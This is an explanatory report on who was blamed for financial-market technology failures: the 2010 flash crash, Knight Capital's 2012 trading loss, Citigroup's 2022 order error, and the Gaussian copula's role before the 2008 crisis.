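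The investigators' report did not mention the program's designer. Flood reported in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that the algorithm belonged to Waddell & Reed's broker, Barclays Capital, and had handled much larger trades without trouble. A CFTC spokesman replied that investigators had interviewed both firms and were confident in their description of the algorithm. The agency would not say whether investigators had spoken to the Barclays engineers responsible for the algorithm.

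CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini trading. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending a customer and its own market, which it said had "functioned properly". But the regulators' figures support its claim about when the contracts were sold. The program had sold about 35,000 by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 as prices recovered.

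Nanex, a firm that sells market data, went further. Waddell & Reed gave it the records of the trades, according to aiCIO, and Nanex concluded that the algorithm was "very well behaved". *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises Nanex's main argument, that the program never took liquidity, meaning it posted offers and waited for buyers instead of accepting whatever price was available. For *The Flash Crash* (2019), the economists Menkveld and Yueshen also obtained data from Waddell & Reed. They found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price, so Nanex was wrong on this point.

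The program's small share of the selling in the worst minutes doesn't rule it out as a cause, because it could have used up the willing buyers before then. But the size of the sale can't be the whole explanation, because similar earlier hedges had not disrupted the market. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that arbitrage between Chicago and the stock market broke down about a minute before the pause. The fund was then selling only to buyers in Chicago, even though buyers elsewhere might have paid more.

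### How trading volume could speed up the sales

Pegging sales to trading volume usually limits their effect on the price, because a busy market can absorb more. The danger is that the seller's own trades may create some of that volume.

A simplified calculation illustrates this feedback loop. Let *S* be the number of contracts the program sells each minute, and *B* the volume that would exist without it. Suppose that each contract it sells leads to *m* contracts of trading, counting the original sale. If nobody resells, *m* is 1. If the contract passes through nine more sales, *m* is 10. Total volume is then *B* + *mS*. A program that sells a share *p* of this volume settles where

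*S* = *p*(*B* + *mS*), which gives *S* = *pB* / (1 − *pm*)

| Trading per contract sold (*m*) | Program's sales at *p* = 0.09 | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10*B* | 1.10*B* |
| 5 | 0.16*B* | 1.82*B* |
| 10 | 0.90*B* | 10*B* |
| 11.1 or more | No stable level | No stable level |

The program follows the same instruction in every row, but it sells nine times as much when *m* is 10 as when nobody resells. When *m* is above 11.1, each round of selling creates enough volume to trigger a larger one.

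The real program differed from this illustration in several ways. It followed the previous minute's volume, so its sales would have climbed gradually. With *m* at 10, they would have been only three-quarters of the way to their stable level after 13 minutes. The program also stopped at 75,000 contracts, and its share of current trading varied, as CME Group's figure of under 5 percent shows. The one-minute delay could explain some of the drop below 9 percent, because 9 percent of the last minute's volume is a smaller share of this minute's if trading is growing. But volume would have had to rise nearly eightfold in three and a half minutes for the delay to explain the whole drop. The program probably also posted offers that nobody accepted as the price fell below them.

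The published figures allow a crude estimate of *m*. If 75,000 contracts were at most 9 percent of the volume, at least 833,000 contracts changed hands in those 20 minutes, or about 42,000 a minute. Volume for the whole hour was 1.6 million, according to CME Group's testimony to the Senate (Duffy, 2010), which leaves about 19,000 a minute for the other 40 minutes. Had the program caused the entire difference, *m* would have been about 6, and the loop would have roughly doubled the program's sales but not increased them without limit. The estimate could be too high because it attributes other people's selling to the program, or too low because the comparison period includes the busy minutes after the crash.

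The loop also leaves out prices. HackerNoon's *How Trading Algorithms Can Trigger Flash Crashes* describes a simulated market in which raising the program's share of volume deepened the crash, but only up to a share of about 5 percent. Above that, low prices attracted enough long-term buyers to absorb the sales. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) reports simulations in which the chance of a crash depended critically on the program's share of volume and the time between its orders. A deployer can easily change both settings.

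### High-frequency traders

High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, had been popular suspects from the start. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, thought the October report had found the "complete opposite" of the earlier consensus. Dave Cummings, who owned the high-frequency trading firm Tradebot, welcomed the change and published a letter entitled "Waddell Stupidity Caused The Crash", which Themis Trading's *The Internalizers and The Flash Crash; Let's Talk Real Villains* (2010) quoted. Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, still blamed high-frequency traders, and told Flood that they had resold the contracts so quickly that liquidity dried up.

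Kirilenko and colleagues had much better data than either man. They had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts, and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They first looked for intermediaries, who trade all day but hold little. An intermediary had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and its position during the day had to stay close to its end-of-day position. They called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the others market makers. They assigned these labels using only data from 3 to 5 May, so an account's behaviour in the crash could not affect its label.

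| | High-frequency traders | Market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number active, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest net holding, in contracts | About 4,000 | About 1,500 |

The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. The data also contain strong evidence against the fund. Between 2:32 and the pause, accounts reducing their positions that day sold 33,944 more contracts than accounts increasing theirs bought. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without those sales, and if nobody else had acted differently, long-term buying and selling would have been nearly equal.

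Kirilenko and colleagues then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. They found no significant change in this relationship for high-frequency traders as prices fell, although it did change for market makers. The published paper therefore gives little support to the idea that high-frequency traders suddenly panicked or malfunctioned.

Their usual behaviour could still have made the fall worse. On ordinary days, these 16 accounts made about 34 percent of the sales that accepted a buyer's standing offer. Their share rose to 55 percent in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. Just before the pause on 6 May, as the price fell sharply, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made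 it worse. This is compatible with the later finding that they traded as usual.

Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on completed trades, so they could not see which firms had withdrawn their offers to buy. Their work was also not independent of the official account, because all four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the regulators had drawn on a preliminary version of their analysis.

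In the simulated market of *Rock around the Clock* (2014), flash crashes occurred only when high-frequency traders were present. Even if that is true of real markets, it doesn't make any particular firm guilty. In the official account, the sell program followed its rule and the fast firms avoided large holdings, as they did every day, so the crash came almost entirely from how their trades interacted.

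### Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a 37-year-old who traded E-minis from his home in Hounslow. The US Department of Justice accused him of fraud and manipulation, and the CFTC brought a parallel civil case. According to NDTV, American regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a part in the flash crash. Their 2010 report did not mention him.

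The charges centred on spoofing, which means placing orders that a trader does not intend to carry out, in order to mislead others (farmdoc daily, 2015). Sarao used modified commercial software to place large offers to sell, a few steps above the best price. The software kept moving these offers as the market moved, so buyers rarely reached them. Other traders could see the offers and might conclude that many people wanted to sell. The US government estimated that he earned almost $900,000 on the day of the crash and $40 million between 2010 and 2014 (*U.K. trader linked to 2010 flash crash*, Arkansas Democrat-Gazette).

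Officials were careful about how much of the crash they attributed to Sarao. DW's *UK trader arrested over role in 'Flash Crash'* (2015) quoted the CFTC's view that his conduct was "at least significantly" responsible. The agency's enforcement director meant responsible for an imbalance between buy and sell orders, which he called one of the conditions that led to the crash. According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao's offers made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini book at times that day. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

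Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the claim with every order in the E-mini book, recorded to the millisecond. They confirmed that offers to sell had piled up away from the best price in the hour before the crash, in a pattern consistent with spoofing. They then used data from 34 trading days to estimate how such imbalances affected the price over the next five seconds. By their estimate, offers of 2,400 contracts, Sarao's typical size, at the prices he favoured lowered the E-mini by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with a fall of about 500 basis points in the crash.

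Similar imbalances had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash. Aldrich and colleagues also found weaker statistical evidence that Sarao's kind of order affected prices when they left out 6 May, as one would expect if his program happened to be busy on a day when prices fell for other reasons. They judged it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and thought the regulators' 2010 explanation fitted the data.

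Their estimate is limited because it measures the average effect of an imbalance over a few seconds or minutes, whereas Sarao kept his offers in place for much longer on a day when traders were already nervous. They acknowledged that other firms' algorithms may have been monitoring these distant offers and may have stopped trading because of them. Nobody outside those firms could check. But such an unknown reaction would be hard to foresee, so Sarao's offers could have met the "but-for" test of causation without him being to blame for the crash.

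Whether Sarao had caused the crash mattered for his sentence, because US guidelines take account of losses that an offender could reasonably have foreseen, as World Finance's *Did the Hound of Hounslow cause the 2010 flash crash?* explained. But no court had to settle it. A grand jury indicted him on 22 counts, and after his extradition he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Neither offence required proof that he had caused a crash. He also agreed to pay $38.6 million in the civil case and accepted a permanent trading ban. In January 2020, the judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for no further prison time, citing his extensive cooperation.

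In 2018 prosecutors also charged a designer, the programmer Jitesh Thakkar, with conspiracy and with helping Sarao to spoof. Thakkar's company had written a later trading tool for Sarao, not the software that Sarao used on the day of the crash. Sarao testified at the trial in 2019. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

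### The remedies and 24 August 2015

Most of the remedies did not depend on finding a culprit. Exchanges began testing automatic pauses for individual shares in June 2010 and clearer rules for cancelling trades in September, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* noted. Both started before the regulators published their case against the fund. In December, new rules ended stub quotes, which had let Accenture trade at a cent, by requiring market makers to post prices reasonably close to the current one. In its statement defending the seller, CME Group had also asked for pauses, uniform price limits, an end to stub quotes and fixed rules for cancelling trades.

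Price bands replaced the pauses for individual shares from April 2013. Under this system, known as limit up-limit down, a share cannot trade more than a set percentage above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies, the limit is 5 percent for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The E-mini's quick recovery was weaker evidence for the benefit of pauses than it seemed. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund fell further and further behind during the crash. The reporting system began to label these trades as late when the delay reached 90 seconds, at almost the same time as the five-second pause and the start of the price recovery. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea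 preliminary, and the pause itself may have helped to clear the delay.

The bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent American shares down at the opening. The Dow fell by almost 1,100 points within minutes, and SEC researchers later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. The bands prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades, but some funds fell by more than a third, far more than the shares they held. Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds, but they could not do this safely while some of those shares were not trading. Trading in some funds resumed at poor prices and soon stopped again. The safeguard had interrupted the kind of arbitrage whose breakdown Menkveld and Yueshen saw as a cause of the 2010 crash. The exchanges later changed how they restarted trading after a halt.

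The regulators also wanted better records. In May 2010 their staff complained that trading data were neither standardised nor easy to collect, and they needed almost five months to reconstruct one afternoon. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a database of orders and trades across the American stock and options markets. It adopted the rule in 2012, but firms did not begin reporting until 2020. The SEC did not need a culprit to see that the existing records were inadequate, though such a database can help investigators identify one. The database would not have revealed Sarao's offers, because it does not cover futures.

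Punishing Sarao and banning him from trading required naming him. Those measures removed one manipulator but did not change how the market handled a large sale. A restriction on programs like the fund's would have followed more directly from the official explanation. In February 2011, the agencies' advisory committee suggested that they consider restricting extremely large orders that disrupt trading, but the agencies did not impose a general limit on orders pegged to volume.

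## Who was blamed for Knight Capital's trading loss?

Orders from Knight Capital and its customers made up about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Nobody found a defective program behind the flash crash. The SEC did find one at Knight and identified the year in which the firm broke it, but people still disagreed about whom to blame.

### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

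SMARS, the automated router that failed, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. The SEC's order of October 2013 gives the fullest history of the failure.

The dormant program in SMARS was Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved Power Peg's share counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After that change, Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was full. If it was buying 1,000 shares for a customer 100 at a time, it would continue after the tenth purchase until somebody switched it off. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change, but the defect did no harm for seven years because nobody used the program.

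In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, which was due to open on 1 August. To turn the new code on, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker sent with an order) that had formerly activated Power Peg. The firm intended to delete Power Peg from every server, which would have made reusing the flag safe. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

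At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff the 97 emails that nobody acted on, which described an error as "Power Peg disabled". When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but the router never received that information.

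Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account received trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these had come from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where that code was working.

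Restoring the last working version is a normal response to a failed update, but at Knight it increased the damage because the old version was safe only while no orders carried the flag.

| | Seven servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Power Peg present but unused | Power Peg present but unused |
| Market opening, 1 August | New code fills flagged orders correctly | Power Peg trades without stopping |
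| After staff removed the new code | Power Peg trades without stopping | Power Peg trades without stopping |

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, it made up more than half of all trading, and their prices moved by over 10 percent. The final trading loss was $461.1 million, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012). Five days after the accident, Knight raised $400 million by selling investors preferred stock convertible into about 73 percent of the company, according to a company filing quoted in *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (Mondo Visione, 2012).

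### The company and the press

In a statement on 2 August, Knight attributed the loss to a "technology issue" related to the installation of trading software, which it said it had since removed (reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Provides Update Regarding August 1st Disruption To Routing*, 2012). The new code worked wherever the technician had installed it, and removing it had made things worse, but a reader of the statement would naturally have suspected the new program.

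The chief executive, Thomas Joyce, appeared on Bloomberg Television the same day. He called the problem "a bug, but a large bug" and said "Technology breaks", according to InvestmentNews' *Knight has 'all hands on deck' after $440 million bug* (2012). He also spoke that day of people doing stupid things, which he attributed to "a culture of risk" (Rexrode, 2012). He had therefore blamed both the technology and the staff before anyone outside the firm could have examined the code.

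By September Joyce could explain the failure better. The new program had activated old software, and "In effect, we kicked the beehive", he told a conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). He also argued that a firm should be able to undo trades made in error, and should not be at risk because of "some knucklehead or series of knuckleheads". An article reposted by BINUS University, *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*, placed these people in IT in its headline, but Joyce had not said in the quoted remark that they worked there.

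Joyce had a financial reason to make mistakes sound forgivable. The New York Stock Exchange had cancelled trades in only the six affected stocks whose prices had swung by at least 30 percent. Knight had to bear the loss on the rest, because the cancellation rules, which reassured other traders, prevented it from passing that loss on to them. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, called the event "unacceptable" but thought that these rules and the trading pauses, both introduced after the flash crash, had limited its impact, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012).

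The press tended to blame the machine. The Independent wrote of a "rogue computer trading programme". Dennis Kelleher, head of the pressure group Better Markets, blamed high-speed computerized trading in general and thought regulators were not equipped to monitor it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital Group hustling to find a buyer or secure funding* (2012). Even after the official findings, Pfeifer (2013), in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, wrote that the SEC had faulted Knight for a "software glitch", although the article also explained that the case was about missing safeguards.

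Popular retellings often focus on the technician who missed the eighth server. The SEC mentioned the technician in one sentence, without a name, and did not charge them. Allspaw (2019) recalled that after the accident, many people on blogs and social media gave advice about what Knight's staff should have done. In an earlier essay on the blog Kitchen Soap, he had asked whether the technician's colleagues had offered support or the firm had just fired the technician. Operators are often blamed for failures that other people made possible, and the technician had no part in the recorded decisions of 2003 and 2005.

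### The SEC's case against the firm

The SEC brought its case under the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. One of the rule's targets was a practice in which brokers let customers trade directly on an exchange under the broker's own identifier, with no checks in between. Schapiro compared this to lending your car to a friend without a licence, as Langton (2010), in *SEC bans ‘unfiltered’ access to markets*, reported. The rule also covers a broker's own trading. It requires brokers to:

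- set limits on credit and capital in advance, and block orders that would exceed them
- block orders that are obviously wrong, such as duplicates
- keep a written description of their controls and review at least once a year whether they work
- have the chief executive certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight and found violations of all four requirements. Knight had checks at several earlier points in its system, but none that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. Someone had to watch the main monitoring tool, which did not display the limits, sent no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

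By a rough calculation, an automatic limit could have prevented most of the loss. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, growing by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the router would have exceeded the $2 million limit in less than a second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. Knight lost $461 million, about 7 percent of the value of its positions. The same percentage loss on $100 million would have been about $7 million.

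Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and decided that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012, Joyce signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error he had not noticed, and that he believed the firm complied. Eight senior employees had contributed to a report with a similar error.

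Of the SEC's findings, the one about the certificate does the least to explain the loss. If the certificate had been worded correctly, it would have been false, because the controls were inadequate, and the router would have behaved the same way. The finding did make senior management answerable for the review, but only formally, because the SEC charged the company and no individuals.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty gave it little extra reason to be careful, because the trading loss had already cost it almost 40 times as much. Joyce resigned in July 2013, two days after the merger was complete, according to *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (Los Angeles Times, 2013). *Lifetime Achievement* (Flanagan, 2014), the article that called him "ultimately accountable", was written to mark an award and gave him a "winning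 grade" for his response to the crisis.

### The order as a lesson

Knight had made a similar mistake in October 2011, ten months before the disaster. It used test data for a weekend exercise in recovering from a breakdown, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still generating prices from that data. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only "the exact problem at hand" when it should have asked whether any of its systems could send mistaken orders.

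Parts of the SEC's order have the same fault. The agency argued that a "simple double-check" of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have averted the loss, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Each remedy fits the accident that had just happened. Such "if only" reasoning is common. *Choosing remedies after accidents*, by Morris, Moore and Sim, reports experiments in which it led many people to choose remedies aimed at human behaviour.

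Allspaw asked why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the new code, which the SEC did not explain. If an installation tool had wrongly reported success, a second technician double-checking the same report would have been misled too, and Knight would have needed a better tool more than a second reviewer. Allspaw also asked whether the staff had seen such emails before and had reason to trust them. If the system sent hundreds of harmless warnings every week, the staff could easily have ignored these 97, even though they seem impossible to miss in hindsight.

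Some of Allspaw's other objections are weaker. He complained that the SEC never explored why Knight had moved the counter, but the SEC explained later in its order that Knight wanted to use it in another application. He also argued that regulators judge controls "reasonably designed" only if no accident follows. A reader who signed as JC replied that the SEC had asked for pre-trade limits years before the accident. JC was right about the limits, which the rule required in 2010, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Hindsight bias is therefore a weak objection to the SEC's findings about capital limits, though it is a good one to its treatment of the emails.

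The broader findings also apply to other kinds of error. A limit on the firm's total position works whatever the cause, including the test data behind the 2011 error. The SEC also made Knight hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software for all its critical systems and to certify that its controls were adequate. But the order required the consultant to report only to the firm and the SEC's staff. Anything the consultant learned about how Knight's engineers worked could therefore stay private, leaving other firms with only a list of violations to learn from.

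That list had some use, because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the market access rule and lawyers read the order to find out what the rule meant in practice. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to compare their own controls with the failings at Knight.

### Regulation SCI

In March 2013 the SEC proposed a wider rule on technology, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), and adopted it in November 2014. The market access rule mainly limits the orders a broker can send, while Regulation SCI deals with how firms design, test, maintain and monitor their systems. It covers exchanges, clearing agencies (which settle trades) and large alternative trading systems, among others, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2014).

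The new rule is more useful for learning from failure. Firms must correct a serious breakdown, notify the SEC and inform those affected, but the breakdown is not in itself a violation (Gibson Dunn, 2014), so a firm can report one without automatically confessing to an offence. Under the market access rule, by contrast, outsiders learned the details of Knight's failure through a prosecution 14 months later.

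Knight's accident may have influenced Regulation SCI, but most firms like Knight do not have to follow it. The regulation applied to about 44 organisations at first, and the SEC declined to extend it to brokers in general, according to Mondaq. In 2023 the SEC proposed to cover a broader range of firms, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others (LexBlog, *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules*, 2025; Proskauer, *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*).

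### Citigroup's trading error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million, but typed the value into the box for the number of units and created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reconstructed what followed in its *Final Notice* (2024).

A pop-up window showed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell it in small pieces over the rest of the day. Further controls suspended many of those pieces. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. An index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes,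 and the bank lost $48 million.

Citigroup's accident began with a trader's typing mistake, which the software carried out correctly. But the main missing control, a block on baskets that were too large in total, was much like the one Knight had lacked. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since May 2013, but its London desk still had none nine years later. London did limit the size of each item in a basket, but the limit of $2 billion was far too high.

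The FCA treated warnings more carefully than the SEC had. It criticised Citigroup for a poorly designed pop-up alert that people could dismiss without reading, rather than presenting the alert as an opportunity the trader should have taken. It also described the monitoring failures in enough detail for another bank to look for them. The usual monitoring team was on leave, its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts, and a second team's software filtered out all but eight of them. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

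The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33.9 million. As with Knight, the penalties fell on the firm that deployed the system. Citigroup's mistaken order was far larger than Knight's, but it lost only about a tenth as much because it had partial controls. The comparison supports the SEC's emphasis on limits, because the same kind of control would have helped against both Citigroup's typing error and Knight's programming error.

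### Why the fault was traceable

Of these disasters, Knight's loss most clearly came from a defect. If the counter had worked in 2012 and every other mistake had still happened, the eighth server would have run an obsolete program, but the program would have stopped once it had filled the 212 orders. Knight would probably have had a confusing morning and a small loss. No single repair like this was available for the flash crash, in which the sell program and the fast traders mostly followed their ordinary rules.

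Allspaw disagreed with this reading. He quoted the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who had told an SEC meeting that in many accidents every component works as expected and the surprise comes from how they interact. Knight's accident did need several conditions, since the broken counter was harmless without the reused flag and the missed server. But the counter did not work as its designers intended. An engineer could have found that out in 2005 by running Power Peg on its own, without knowing the New York Stock Exchange's plans for 2012.

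Tracing the fault to design and deployment is informative here because each step leads to a precaution that other firms can copy. They can delete programs they no longer use, avoid giving an old flag a new meaning, retest everything that depends on a piece of code before moving it, and check automatically that all servers run the same version. Before restoring old software, they can check that it is still safe with the orders now arriving. Firms can take these precautions without knowing who moved the counter, though an investigator would need to talk to that person to find out why nobody retested Power Peg.

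Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, used 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm to study which accidents better management can prevent. They compared two schools of thought. Sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to intervene. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, believe that constant attention to small failures can prevent large ones. Min and Borch recommended that trading firms adopt these organisations' habits, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's.

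They doubted that the same habits would protect the market as a whole, and argued that these habits could sometimes make it less stable. For example, a well-run firm might switch off its programs at the first sign of trouble. That would have prevented most of Knight's loss, but if many firms do it while prices are falling, sellers are left without buyers, as they were in May 2010.

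## Who is blamed when a financial model is wrong?

Unlike Knight's router, which did something its designers never intended, a financial model can compute exactly what its designers intended and still be badly wrong because its assumptions don't fit the world. The best-known example is the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks and credit rating agencies used before the 2008 crisis to estimate how likely many borrowers were to default together.

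### What the formula computes

Suppose two companies each have a 2 percent chance of defaulting in the next five years. The chance that both default is 1 in 2,500 if their defaults are unrelated, and 1 in 50 if they always default together. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities like these into a joint one. The Gaussian copula does this using the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a correlation that sets how strongly the companies' defaults are linked.

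MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, traced the simplest version to the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek, who developed it between 1987 and 1991. One way to write it gives each borrower a hidden score for financial health:

score = sqrt(*r*) × *M* + sqrt(1 − *r*) × *Z*

*M* is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and *Z* is the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores of any two borrowers have a correlation of *r*. A borrower defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the chance of default is *p*. In a very large pool of equal loans, individual luck averages out, and the share of loans that default, *L*, depends only on the economy. Vasicek showed that the chance of *L* being no higher than *x* is

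P(*L* ≤ *x*) = *N*[(sqrt(1 − *r*) × *N*⁻¹(*x*) − *N*⁻¹(*p*)) / sqrt(*r*)]

Here *N* gives the probability that a normal variable falls below a certain value, and *N*⁻¹ reverses that calculation. With *p* at 2 percent, the formula produces these figures:

| Correlation (*r*) | Chance that fewer than 0.5% of loans default | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
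| 0.1 | 11% | 0.004% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 2.4% |

In every row, an average of 2 percent of the loans default. As the correlation rises, very good and very bad results both become more likely, until the whole pool behaves like a single loan.

This mattered because of collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank creates a CDO by pooling bonds or loans and selling investors claims on the income in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses and pays the most interest. The senior tranche loses money only after losses have wiped out the tranches below it. The last column shows the chance that a senior tranche loses money, assuming it is safe until 20 percent of the pool is lost and lenders recover nothing from defaulters. That chance is about 1 in 28,000 at a correlation of 0.1, but about 1 in 146 at 0.3. Whoever chose the correlation therefore largely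 decided how much of a risky pool could be sold as safe.

### How David Li became famous

Vasicek's version covered a single period, so it could not show when a borrower would default. David X. Li, a statistician who had also trained as an actuary, removed that limit in work he published in 2000. He treated a company's default like the death of a spouse, an idea he borrowed from research on annuities for married couples. Insurers had assumed that the deaths of husband and wife were independent, although people are more likely to die after losing a spouse. Three actuarial researchers used copulas to allow for this "broken heart" effect and found that it reduced the value of a joint annuity by about 5 percent.

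The journalist Felix Salmon made Li famous outside finance with his Wired article *Recipe for Disaster: The Formula that Killed Wall Street* (2009). Salmon predicted that Li's formula would "go down in history as instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses" of the crisis. Other newspapers repeated the charge. *Copulas in Finance* lists an example from The Star, "Meet the man whose big idea felled Wall Street". The Economist, however, published a defence of the formula in April 2009.

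Salmon's article assigned blame more carefully than its subtitle did. He quoted Kai Gilkes, who had worked at rating agencies for ten years, as saying that "Li can't be blamed" because he only invented the model. Salmon then blamed the bankers who misinterpreted it, and argued that the real danger came from every trader adopting it. He reported that the Stanford professor Darrell Duffie had repeatedly warned banks not to use the copula for valuation or risk management. Li had told The Wall Street Journal in 2005 that very few people understood the essence of the model. Paul Wilmott, a lecturer in quantitative finance whom Salmon quoted against the formula, wrote in *Copulas and Cults* that poor training and herd behaviour were far more serious problems than any single model.

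Salmon therefore blamed the formula, its designer, its users and the whole market in one article. His readers mostly remembered the formula and Li.

### Why banks kept a formula they distrusted

The formula may have been popular because people believed it. A 2009 essay from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, asserted that rating agencies, risk managers and traders had treated the copula's prices as "completely reliable".

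MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, however, found that some of the people who built and used the models in investment banks were criticising the formula before the crisis. Their two articles draw on 114 interviews, including 29 with quants. Most of the interviews took place after the crisis began, when a quant had good reason to claim early doubts. But they had interviewed eight quants before the summer of 2007, and five of those had volunteered an opinion of the formula. Four criticised it, including three who had helped to develop it, and one called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation". Only the fifth, the most junior, came close to defending it.

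Five people are a small sample, but their complaints were specific. The formula assumed one correlation for a whole pool, yet traders could match market prices only by using a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones. The formula also failed publicly in May 2005, when the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford and several hedge funds lost heavily on CDO trades. On some days the standard models could not reproduce market prices at any correlation, but banks kept using them.

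MacKenzie and Spears explained this by looking at what the formula did for an organisation apart from predicting defaults.

- It gave traders a common language. Two CDOs are hard to compare, but traders could run the formula backwards to turn each price into an "implied correlation" and negotiate over that. A trader with a better private model still had to speak in the numbers everyone else used.
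- It let banks record profits early. If a trader sold a ten-year contract for 100 and the model valued it at 95, the bank could book the difference of 5 at once, which increased that year's bonus. Otherwise it had to book a tenth of the profit each year, and the trader would probably have left before the end.
- It satisfied the people who checked the traders. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors wanted to see that the inputs to such valuations came from the market. They accepted correlations that the standard formula extracted from market prices. Risk managers used the same formula to decide whether a trader had protected a position properly.

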